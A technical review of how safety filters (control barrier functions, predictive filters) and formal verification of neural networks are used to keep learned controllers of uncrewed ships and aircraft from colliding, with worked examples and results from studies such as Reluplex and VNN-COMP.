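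The simulated instruments were also free of error. At sea, an error of a few degrees in the other ship's heading can make a head-on encounter look like a crossing and change the own ship's duty. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) combines a learned policy for unmanned vessels with a filter that keeps a greater distance when position estimates are less certain. The combined system succeeded in 82.0 per cent of simulations with ten other ships, a larger number of ships than the policy was trained with. This was a much harder task than an encounter between two ships, so the result does not isolate the effect of the uncertain measurements.

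Krasowski and Althoff did not test their controller at sea and name real-world trials as future work. Cui and colleagues tested their policy at sea on a 17-ton vessel travelling at 10 knots. They had randomly varied the currents, measurements and commands during training, and the vessel completed its trials without a collision. A version that could not use past observations steered erratically and collided despite its mask, because the mask's assumption of straight-line motion did not fit a heavy vessel in a turn. The coastlines and fixed obstacles in these trials existed only on the computer's chart, and an operator on board could take over at any time.

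## Can a guard handle continuous rudder and speed commands?

Krasowski and Althoff's guard can check every action because its policy has only 49 to choose from. A real rudder can take any angle within its range and an engine can deliver any level of thrust, so a policy that commands them directly has infinitely many actions, and no program can check them one by one, as masking requires. Checking a grid of sample commands would leave the commands between them unverified. With rudder angles from −35 to 35 degrees in steps of one degree, and thrust from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 1 per cent, the guard would have to check 7,171 commands at every time step, and these checks still wouldn't establish whether a rudder angle of 12.5 degrees is safe.

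A guard for continuous commands usually describes the safe commands by inequalities instead. It then applies projection, which replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe command. If the policy proposes the command p, the guard solves

minimise ‖u − p‖² over all commands u that satisfy the safety condition

and executes the solution. A safe proposal passes unchanged, because nothing is nearer to p than p itself. The difficulty lies in the safety condition. A computer must be able to solve the problem in a fraction of a second, and the chosen command must leave the ship in a state where a safe command still exists at the next step.

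### A limit on how fast the distance may shrink

Control barrier functions are a common way to write such a condition. A barrier function h assigns a number to every state, positive or zero if the state is safe and negative if it is not. The guard then limits how fast h may fall. In the definition that Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) use in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, the simplest case is

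dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The nearer the system is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach that edge.

A controller that decides once every Δt seconds needs a version for discrete steps. Over a short step, h changes by about Δt × dh/dt, so the condition allows it to fall by at most αΔt × h. Writing γ for αΔt gives

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with γ between 0 and 1.

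If this holds at every step, h after k steps is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so if h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

Suppose two ships must stay at least 500 metres apart, and h is the distance between them minus 500 metres. If they are 1,500 metres apart, h is 1,000 metres. With γ at 0.1, h may fall by at most a tenth in one step, to 900 metres. A step lasts 10 seconds, so the closing speed can be at most 10 metres per second. If the policy proposes a command that would close the distance at 14 metres per second, h would fall to 860 metres, so the guard reduces the closing speed to 10 metres per second.

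If the policy kept proposing 14 metres per second, the limit would tighten as follows:

| Time | Distance | h | Highest closing speed in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,500 m | 1,000 m | 10 m/s |
| 10 s | 1,400 m | 900 m | 9 m/s |
| 60 s | 1,031 m | 531 m | 5.3 m/s |
| 120 s | 782 m | 282 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 300 s | 542 m | 42 m | 0.4 m/s |

The value of γ determines how early the guard intervenes. With γ = 1, the condition requires only that h is not negative after the next step, so the guard is no better than one that looks one step ahead. It would accept a closing speed of 100 metres per second at 1,500 metres.

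The discrete condition covers only the moments when the controller decides. Two ships passing each other can be 500 metres apart at both ends of a step and slightly closer in between. At a relative speed of 14 metres per second, the difference is at most about 5 metres, so a small extra margin is enough to cover it.

This h also contains no traffic rules. In the crossing of two ships at 6 metres per second, the distance shrinks by about 8.5 metres per second. The guard would first intervene when the ships are about 1,350 metres apart, 159 seconds before the predicted collision. By then, a give-way ship would be about two minutes past the 130-second deadline for its starboard turn in the crossing rule R3.

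### What a proof must show about h

The argument that h never becomes negative assumes that the guard can always find a command that satisfies the condition. An engineer therefore has to prove that such a command exists in every state where h ≥ 0, whatever the other ship does within its assumed limits. This makes the states with h ≥ 0 an invariant set, and only then is h a valid barrier function.

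Distance minus 500 metres fails this test for a real ship. Suppose the closing speed of 14 metres per second comes from two ships meeting head-on at 7 metres per second each. The container ship that Krasowski and Althoff modelled can brake at 0.048 metres per second squared and turn at 0.03 radians per second. If it brakes and turns as hard as it can for 10 seconds, the average closing speed falls only to about 13.7 metres per second. The guard has to bring it down to 10, which no available command can do, even though the ships are still 1,500 metres apart and h is far above zero. The calculation above worked only because it assumed the guard could set the closing speed directly.

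A valid h has to account for what the ship can still do. For a ship heading straight for a fixed obstacle at speed v, with maximum braking a, one can use

h = distance − 500 m − v²/(2a)

The last term is the braking distance, 510 metres at 7 metres per second, so the ship must start braking at least 1,010 metres from the obstacle. Full braking reduces the actual distance and the braking distance by the same amount, so h stays constant and a suitable command always exists.

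If the obstacle is another ship, stopping may not end the danger, and the own ship may have to turn. Whether it can turn in time depends on its speed, heading and turning rate, and on the other ship's position and motion. Finding a function of all these quantities is hard, and proving that a suitable command exists everywhere is harder.

The two controls also differ in how quickly they take effect. Thrust changes the ship's velocity at once, while a turning force changes the turning rate first, then the heading, and only then the direction of travel. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* notes that thrust and turning force therefore do not generally appear together in a condition built directly from relative motion. Under such a condition, turning could appear to have no immediate effect, and the guard could end up relying on thrust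 alone in every encounter.

### Planning an escape at every step

A predictive safety filter plans a short sequence of commands at every step, so it doesn't need one formula that covers all states. It keeps the first command as close as possible to the policy's proposal and checks that the planned track is safe. The plan must end in a terminal set, which is a set of states from which a prepared controller can keep the ship safe forever. The filter executes only the first command, then plans again.

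The terminal set guarantees that the filter will always have a safe plan at the next step. Suppose the filter has found a safe plan of 50 commands and executes the first. The other 49 are still safe, and they lead into the terminal set, where the prepared controller can supply a fiftieth. The filter can fall back on this plan whatever the policy proposes next. The terminal set can be small and simple because the filter plans a path into it from states outside it, whereas a barrier function has to cover every state in which the guard operates.

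Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, built such a filter for a simulation of CyberShip II, a 1:70 replica of a supply ship. Unlike Krasowski and Althoff's container ship, the simulated ship slides sideways in turns and responds gradually to forces. The policy commands a forward force and a turning force. The filter plans 25 seconds ahead, in 50 half-second steps. Time scales with the square root of length for model ships, so this corresponds to about three and a half minutes at full size.

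Every planned position must be at least 5 metres from any hazard zone. The zone around another ship is a circle whose radius is that ship's length. The filter finds coasts and other fixed obstacles with a simulated laser scanner and draws a circle of 8 metres around each detected point. At the end of the plan, the ship must have an additional buffer and be moving and turning slowly enough for the prepared controller to keep it within that buffer.

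The engineer's weighting of the controls determines which safe command counts as nearest. Vaaler and colleagues penalized a change in thrust a hundred times more than a comparable change in turning force, so the filter tends to steer around an obstacle instead of slowing down. Solving the whole problem took less than 10 milliseconds on average.

### Tests on random and real maps

Vaaler and colleagues trained one policy with the filter and one without, then ran each in 100 new voyages per test. The results on random maps, and on a map of the Trondheim fjord with recorded ship traffic, were:

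| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles | 2% | 0% |
| Fixed obstacles and moving ships | 4% | 0% |
| The same, with currents and other disturbances | 5% | 0% |
| Trondheim: crossing a fjord with traffic | 17% | 0% |

The filter made the largest difference early in training. With fixed obstacles, the unfiltered ship crashed in about 40 per cent of voyages during the first 200,000 time steps, while the filtered one never crashed. The comparison is less fair with moving ships, because the filter was given the other ships' positions and velocities while the unfiltered policy had only its laser scanner. When the filter also had only the scanner, it no longer prevented every collision in training.

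Vaaler and colleagues also checked whether policies trained behind the filter learn to avoid obstacles by themselves, by switching the filter off and testing them among fixed obstacles. The policy trained with a penalty for being close to obstacles avoided collisions in 99 per cent of voyages. The rate was 94 per cent with only a penalty for corrections by the filter, and 23 per cent with neither penalty. The penalty for closeness was therefore enough by itself, and only the policy trained with neither penalty depended heavily on the filter.

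The filter did not change the proposed command until the last time step before a collision would have become unavoidable, so the ship often came very close to obstacles. This happened because projection is designed to change the command as little as possible. The COLREGs, however, require early and substantial action.

### Why the filter failed in three runs

On two further real maps, the filtered ship collided three times. One collision occurred at Agdenes, where two-way traffic passes through the narrow entrance of the fjord, and two at Sørbuøya, where the ship must find its way through hundreds of small islands. Together with Trondheim, this makes 3 collisions in 300 runs. The theory of predictive safety filters promises none, but only under conditions that this filter met in part:

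| Condition of the theory | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| The own ship moves as predicted | The filter knew the ship's equations but had to estimate the forces of wind, waves and current |
| Obstacles are where the filter predicts | The filter assumed that other ships keep their course and speed |
| The ship can stay safe after the plan ends | Vaaler and colleagues proved this only for a simplified, linear model of the ship |
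| A plan never breaks a limit | The filter could break the distance limits at a cost |

The second condition failed at Agdenes. Another ship was crossing ahead at a safe distance when it turned to starboard, towards the own ship. It was repeating a recorded track and did nothing to avoid a collision. By the time it turned, the own ship no longer had enough thrust and turning ability to escape.

The softened distance limits did not cause this collision. In *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation*, Menges, Von Brandis and Rasheed (2024) use a similar filter to correct a learned controller in a virtual copy of the Trondheim fjord. They explain that a solution may never break a hard constraint, but may break a soft one by some amount, called a slack variable, in return for a penalty. Soft limits ensure that the computer always finds some command. With hard limits,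 the problem would have had no solution once the other ship had turned, and the own ship would have needed a fallback. A filter that allowed for every turn the other ship could make would have kept a greater distance from the start, but it might have found no way through the narrow entrance.

The terminal condition also does not fully account for other ships. It keeps the own ship clear of where they are predicted to be when the plan ends, after 25 seconds. They keep moving after that, so even a ship that follows its predicted track exactly could hit an own ship waiting inside its buffer. The theory therefore fully applies only to fixed obstacles.

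Vaaler and colleagues write that the environments are too complex to identify exactly why the two collisions at Sørbuøya happened. The simplified terminal set, the estimated disturbances and the circles that represent the coastline could all have contributed. The filter had no collisions in 300 runs on random maps, but that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1 per cent.

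### Barrier functions for a mixed fleet

Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, drop the assumption that other vessels continue straight ahead. Their filter is for fleets of uncrewed boats that differ in design, do not share their intentions and meet boats with human pilots. For each neighbour, the filter computes the most dangerous movement that boat could make and requires a command that would still satisfy the barrier condition. Each neighbour adds one linear inequality, so the projection becomes a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

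Their h is the squared distance between two boats minus the square of a safety radius, usually 15 metres. They measure the distance from a point 2 metres forward of the point about which a boat turns, and this forward point swings sideways when the boat turns. If they measured from the turning point itself, the rudder would not appear in the condition, because turning on the spot does not move that point.

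The proof for a single neighbour assumes that the boat knows the neighbour's position, heading, and maximum speed and turning rate, and that it can move its own forward point at least as fast as the neighbour can. Krasowski and Althoff's container ship would not meet the speed assumption, since its top speed is 9.5 metres per second and it allows for other ships travelling at 10. The model also assumes that boats reach any commanded speed or turning rate instantly. With several neighbours, each inequality may be satisfied by some command, but no single command may satisfy them all. The filter then adds slack to the conflicting inequalities, and the proof no longer applies.

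Paine and colleagues tested the filter by sending simulated boats across a 64-metre circle at the same time, at 1 to 2 metres per second. They compared it with a conventional program that follows the COLREGs:

| Method | Distance under 10 m | Collisions (under 3 m) | Extra distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGs program only | 929 | 34 | 3.6% |
| Barrier filter only | 174 | 0 | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 5.4% |

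The counts are per 100,000 encounters. A filter that always satisfied its condition would never let two boats come within 10 metres, because the radius was 15 metres and the forward points account for at most 4 of those metres. The condition therefore failed in at least 174 encounters with the filter alone. The boats still did not collide, probably because the radius left room for error, but the proof does not guarantee this.

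The filter worked best together with the COLREGs traffic rules. The COLREGs program resolved most encounters early and with little detour, so the filter had to handle only the few that became dangerous.

On the water, three different uncrewed boats running programmed behaviours repeated the exercise for an hour with a fourth boat, whose human pilot drove as straight as possible and did not always follow the rules. The uncrewed boats avoided one another and the crewed boat. Paine and colleagues also used the filter with learned behaviours in larger groups, but report only that the results were positive and that the human supervisors felt less stress.

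### Allowing for an uncertain position

The filter in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control* addresses the first of Paine and colleagues' assumptions, that the boat knows where its neighbour is. It estimates the error in the other ship's position and widens the cone of dangerous relative velocities accordingly. Its barrier function also gives credit for the ship's ability to escape. For a ship heading straight at another, it reduces to

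h = 2aΔ + (Δ/T)² − v²

Here Δ is the distance left before the ships are too close, v is the closing speed, a is the available braking deceleration and T is the time needed for a quarter turn. A ship can brake to a stop within Δ if v² is at most 2aΔ, and it can complete the quarter turn in time if v is at most Δ/T. Both thrust and turning force now affect h directly, so the projection can use either.

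The formula may be too permissive, because braking cannot remove the part of the closing speed that comes from the other ship. The claim that a suitable command exists whenever h ≥ 0 therefore needs a proof, but the paper's theorem assumes it. The theorem covers one other ship, moving at constant velocity. It also assumes that h ≥ 0 each time the filter updates its estimate, so it proves only that h stays nonnegative until the next update. In the simulations, the controller ran every tenth of a second.

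The evidence for the filter is mainly experimental. In 1,600 simulated scenarios with three to ten other ships, the learned policy succeeded in 83.6 per cent without a filter, 88.0 per cent with an older barrier filter and 93.6 per cent with the new one. Compliance with the COLREGs hardly changed. The ship handled 49.0 per cent of head-on and give-way encounters correctly without the filter and 52.3 per cent with it.

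### Learning from a network's mistakes

Marzari and colleagues use the policy's errors to decide where a boat needs more room. During training, they record the situations in which the policy collides. Afterwards, a program examines the neighbourhood of each recorded situation and lists the regions where the policy probably chooses an unsafe action. Removing these regions leaves the boat's safe set, and a barrier filter based on distance corrects the policy's speed and turning commands.

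The filter starts from a statistical result, a list that is only probably correct. Marzari and colleagues then state that the remaining set is a valid safe set for a barrier function. They argue that removing closed regions from a compact set (one that is bounded and includes its edges) leaves a compact set. This is not true in general. For example, removing the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, including both ends, from the interval from 0 to 1 leaves two pieces that lack their inner edges. Removing slightly different regions would fix this. The more serious gap is that compactness does not guarantee that the boat can stay in the set, given its limited thrust and the drift of the water.

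In simulation, the filter prevented every collision in 100 test runs of each trained policy, for a wheeled robot and for a small boat exposed to drift and sensor noise. The true collision rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, given only 100 runs. The physical test used only the wheeled robot, among fixed obstacles. The robot collided in about 25 per cent of runs without the filter and reached its goal every time with it.

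## Can the neural network itself be proved to obey a safety property?

A guard gives no assurance about the network itself, so the guard has to stay on for the whole voyage. After training, however, the network is a fixed function, so a program can analyse it before the ship leaves port.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) states the verification problem in its usual form. The verifier takes a network N, a condition P that describes the inputs of interest and a condition Q that describes the unwanted outputs, and determines whether P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold for some input x. If such an input exists, the verifier returns it as a counterexample. If not, the network produces no unwanted output for any input that satisfies P.

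For the property that the ship never turns to port when another ship is crossing nearby from starboard, limits on the 27 inputs define the region. If the network scores its 49 actions and the ship carries out the highest-scoring one, the output is forbidden when any of the 21 actions that include a turn to port scores highest. Marzari and colleagues give a similar property for a small boat near a coastline, in which moving left must never score highest when seven inputs lie within narrow ranges.

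### A network with two neurons

Verification tools mostly deal with ReLU neurons. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 3.

The quickest method passes intervals through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This over-approximation is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it treats the two neurons as independent. The first can reach 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the second only if x₂ is −1, so they can never both be 2.

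An exact method considers each neuron as either on (its input is positive or zero) or off (its input is negative or zero). Within each combination, the network is an ordinary linear formula:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

These four cases cover every input, so y is at most 2 and the property holds.

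### Why the number of cases explodes

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Two layers of 64 neurons, a common size for a network that steers a ship, give about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 10²² years to check them all. Many of the combinations cannot occur for any input, but a program has to identify those before it can skip them.

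No known method removes this difficulty in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

Their proof turns logical puzzles into networks. One such puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses like "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula

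1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

gives 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The network computes this for every clause and adds the results. The sum equals the number of clauses only if all of them are true, so a fast verifier for all networks would also be a fast solver for all such puzzles.

One step of the printed proof needs a repair, though the theorem still holds. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so three inputs of 1/3 each would satisfy a clause. To rule this out, Katz and colleagues compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input x and a small ε, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 the result is 0, which this condition allows. Requiring the result to equal ε fixes the proof, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

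NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It leaves open how long a particular network takes.

### The aircraft networks that became the standard test

Katz and colleagues tried their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system looks up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters.

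The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score. The engineers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

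Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, so they wrote ten properties and tried to prove them. Five of them show the range of results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
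| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |
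| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |

The counterexample confirmed a difference between the network and the table that had already appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, was false for 35 networks. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so the fault lay in the property.

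The Reluplex program extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it. These values may temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and the program repairs the violations as it searches for a counterexample. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after five repairs. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, and splitting about 10 per cent of the neurons often left all the others with only one possible state.

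Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks. The best general-purpose solver answered three within the four-hour limit, while Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

Proof time depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network. In another test, Katz and colleagues checked whether the advice stays the same when every input changes by at most δ, a property called local robustness. For one starting point, the proof took six seconds with δ = 0.01 and four hours with δ = 0.1. A proof of local robustness shows that small measurement errors do not change the advice, but the advice could still be wrong.

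### Bounding many cases at once

The fastest tools today combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. In the two-neuron example, the input z of each neuron lies between −2 and 2. Over that range, ReLU(z) never exceeds z/2 + 1, the line that joins the two ends of its graph. Adding the lines for both neurons gives

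y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This proves that y is at most 3 without splitting into cases. It works better than intervals because the lines are written in terms of the inputs, so x₂ cancels out.

To prove that y is at most 2.5, the program has to branch. It first splits the neuron for x₁ + x₂. If this neuron is off, only the other one contributes, so y is at most 2 and the branch is finished. If it is on, the bound is still 3, so the program splits the other neuron too and gets at most 2 in both cases. This proves the property with three cases instead of four. The saving grows with the network, and with 300 neurons, finishing a branch after ten splits settles all 2²⁹⁰ on/off combinations of the remaining neurons.

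α,β-CROWN, the leading tool of this kind, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, and it processes many branches in parallel on a graphics processor. For networks with few inputs, it can be better to cut up the input region than to split neurons. In the example, plain intervals suffice to prove that y is at most 3 after two cuts. For negative x₁, they give at most 2. For positive x₁, they give at most 3 once the program has treated positive and negative x₂ separately.

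### What current tools can solve

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on rented hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 8 teams and 25 sets of questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets of questions, 24 of them in the main track.

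The 2026 competition included all ten ACAS Xu properties, which give 186 cases when the first four are checked on every network. Three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per case, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The solved cases include the property about strong turns, which Reluplex could not settle in 2017. Part of this progress comes from faster hardware.

Other networks remain harder:

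| Questions about | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Image classifiers with short time limits | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

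"Solved" means that the tool found either a proof or a valid counterexample. Difficulty does not depend on the number of parameters alone, since tools solved nearly all the generated-image questions, which involve networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent. This figure slightly overstates the tools' ability, because almost a third of the questions concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The rate for the 100-category classifiers understates it, because the benchmark's designers removed the questions that a simple method could answer.

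A ship-steering network with 9,000 parameters is smaller than an ACAS Xu network, so today's tools could probably prove or disprove many properties of it. However, it has 27 inputs instead of five, and a useful property would cover a wide range of values for many of them. Verification questions about image networks, by contrast, usually allow each pixel to change only slightly.

The competition also covers properties of control systems. In one benchmark, called cersyve, the network under test combines a policy, the equations of motion and a learned function that describes a supposedly safe set. The tools must decide whether the set is invariant and lies within the safety limits. Three tools solved all 12 questions, and half of the sets were invalid. The systems have two to six state variables, and an encounter between two ships needs at least six.

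### Errors in the verifiers

A verification program can give wrong answers even when the method it implements is sound. VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026, the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Some of these errors are harmless for safety, such as a claimed counterexample that does not actually violate the property.

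The dangerous error is a false proof, which is also harder to detect than a false counterexample. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, except in borderline cases that depend on rounding, but they have no such test for a claimed proof. They notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. Some sets therefore contain hidden counterexamples, and one consists of logical puzzles with known solutions, translated into networks much as in the proof of NP-completeness.

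The problem is more pressing for Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, because its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI programming assistant write it over two months. It solved 3,108 questions, and the organisers counted no errors. It would still be easier to trust if it produced each proof in a form that a small independent program could check. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

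### Running the guard only where the network may fail

An engineer can learn little about how bad a network is from a single counterexample. Marzari and colleagues point out that the network may fail only in a tiny area around that counterexample, or in many places. Corsi and colleagues therefore use the verifier to map the regions where a policy may fail, and run a shield only in those regions.

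Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies on each of two simulated tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves in a plane towards a target and avoids obstacles. In Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way through an unknown area using its own sensors. The five best policies for Particle World reached the target in 91 to 97 per cent of trials and never collided in 100 random trials. Yet the verifier found, for each policy, inputs that led it to choose an unsafe action. None of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe for every input.

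A shield prevented all collisions in Particle World, but it multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40. It changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, so most of this effort was wasted. To avoid the waste, the method of Corsi and colleagues prepares a map before the policy goes into use:

1. A sampling program divides the input space into regions and labels each as probably safe or unsafe.
2. A verifier, Marabou, checks every region with the label "probably safe". If it finds a counterexample, it changes the label to unsafe.
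3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into a much smaller number of larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs computing time but not safety.

During operation, the program looks up the current input on the map and runs the shield only if the input lies in an unsafe region. Elsewhere the policy acts alone. The table shows the results for five policies per task:

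| | Computing time with the shield always on | Computing time with the map | Steps with the shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times the unshielded time | 13 to 22 times | 29 to 45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1 to 62% |

The verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster. Corsi and colleagues skipped it for Mapless Navigation, the more realistic task, to save time. The savings on that task come with only a probabilistic guarantee, because the map is based on sampling alone.

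Computing time is a smaller problem for a ship that decides every ten seconds than for a fast robot. The map could still help a designer by showing where the policy needs more training. A property of single outputs fits some rules better than others. For the crossing rule R3, for example, the network's inputs would have to include the history of the encounter, which a shield would also have to store.

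### Correct outputs can still lead to a collision

The ACAS Xu property about an aircraft straight ahead covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the own aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. At these speeds the aircraft meet in less than a second. Even if the own aircraft began a strong turn at once, it would turn by less than 3 degrees and move about 20 feet to the side. The proof rules out a gross error in the network, but it doesn't show that the system avoids head-on collisions, because that depends on the advice the network gave much earlier. The property also doesn't specify the direction of the turn.

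Even if the region were extended to greater distances, the network could obey the property at every step and still let the ship hit the obstacle. Suppose a verifier has proved that the ship's network always commands a turn when a fixed obstacle lies ahead within 3,000 metres. A network could satisfy this by repeatedly turning the ship right for ten seconds, left for twenty and right again for ten. At 6 metres per second and a turning rate of 0.018 radians per second, the ship would stay within about 11 metres of its original line and hit the obstacle.

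The proof misses this because it covers only one decision at a time. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that an aircraft following the networks' advice avoids a collision.

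## Can the controller and the vehicle together be proved safe for a whole voyage?

To cover a whole voyage, a verifier has to analyse the network and ship together as a closed loop. Researchers either compute every state the loop can reach, step by step, or prove that the loop never leaves a safe set of states, however many steps it runs.

### How errors grow from step to step

Closed-loop reachability analysis alternates between two calculations. A verification program finds which commands the network could give anywhere in the current set of states. The equations of motion then give the states those commands could lead to, which become the set for the next step. Both results are over-approximations, so the error from each step carries over into the next.

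Suppose a ship starts within 100 metres of its planned line, and at each step the network moves it halfway back to the line. After ten steps, the ship is within 0.1 metres of the line. But if a program bounds the network and the motion separately, it finds offsets between −100 and 100 metres and corrections between −50 and 50. Adding the two intervals gives offsets from −150 to 150 metres, because the sum includes impossible cases in which the correction pushes the ship further from the line. After ten steps of this calculation, the interval extends almost 5,800 metres to either side.

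Splitting the set into small cells limits this growth. In the cell from 90 to 100 metres, the correction is between −50 and −45, so the next offset is between 40 and 55 metres. With cells 10 metres wide, the outer limit falls from 100 metres to 60, then 40, 30 and 20. It stays at 20 because the cell from 10 to 20 metres leads to offsets between 0 and 15, which overlap the same cell. Cells 1 metre wide would bring the limit down to 2 metres, but would be ten times as numerous.

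Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, met this problem in a standard test where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They kept dividing cells that could lead back to themselves, and ended with 341,523 cells for only two variables, position and speed. They then proved that the car always reaches the top, even if a disturbance changes its command, which ranges from -1 to 1, by up to 0.25. In simulations with the worst disturbance at every step, the car still reached the top with any disturbance limit below 0.5. Over-approximation accounts for at least part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.5.

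### Proofs for two simplified aircraft systems

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied the method to two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. Here, a near collision means two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
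|---|---|---|
| Advice | Climb or descend | Turn left or right |
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Processor time to bound the networks | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
| Guaranteed separation | 390 feet vertically | 1,046 feet horizontally |

These proofs hold for unlimited time because the set of reachable cells eventually stopped changing. If one step adds no new cell, no later step can add one. VerticalCAS reached this point 29 seconds after the aircraft could first be close horizontally. HorizontalCAS reached it 115 seconds after the aircraft could first be at the same altitude.

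The proofs rest on narrow assumptions. For VerticalCAS, the other aircraft flies level. For HorizontalCAS, it flies in a straight line at 185 feet per second while the own aircraft flies at 200. When Julian and Kochenderfer gave both aircraft the same speed, they could no longer prove safety. They note that the method cannot guarantee safety against an aircraft with at least as much freedom to manoeuvre as the own aircraft, because it could chase the own aircraft into a near collision.

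The proofs also depend on how precisely a pilot follows the advice. The VerticalCAS proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. The HorizontalCAS proof failed with even a slight deviation in the turn rates. When the networks were retrained to give advice more readily, it held with a deviation of 0.2 degrees per second.

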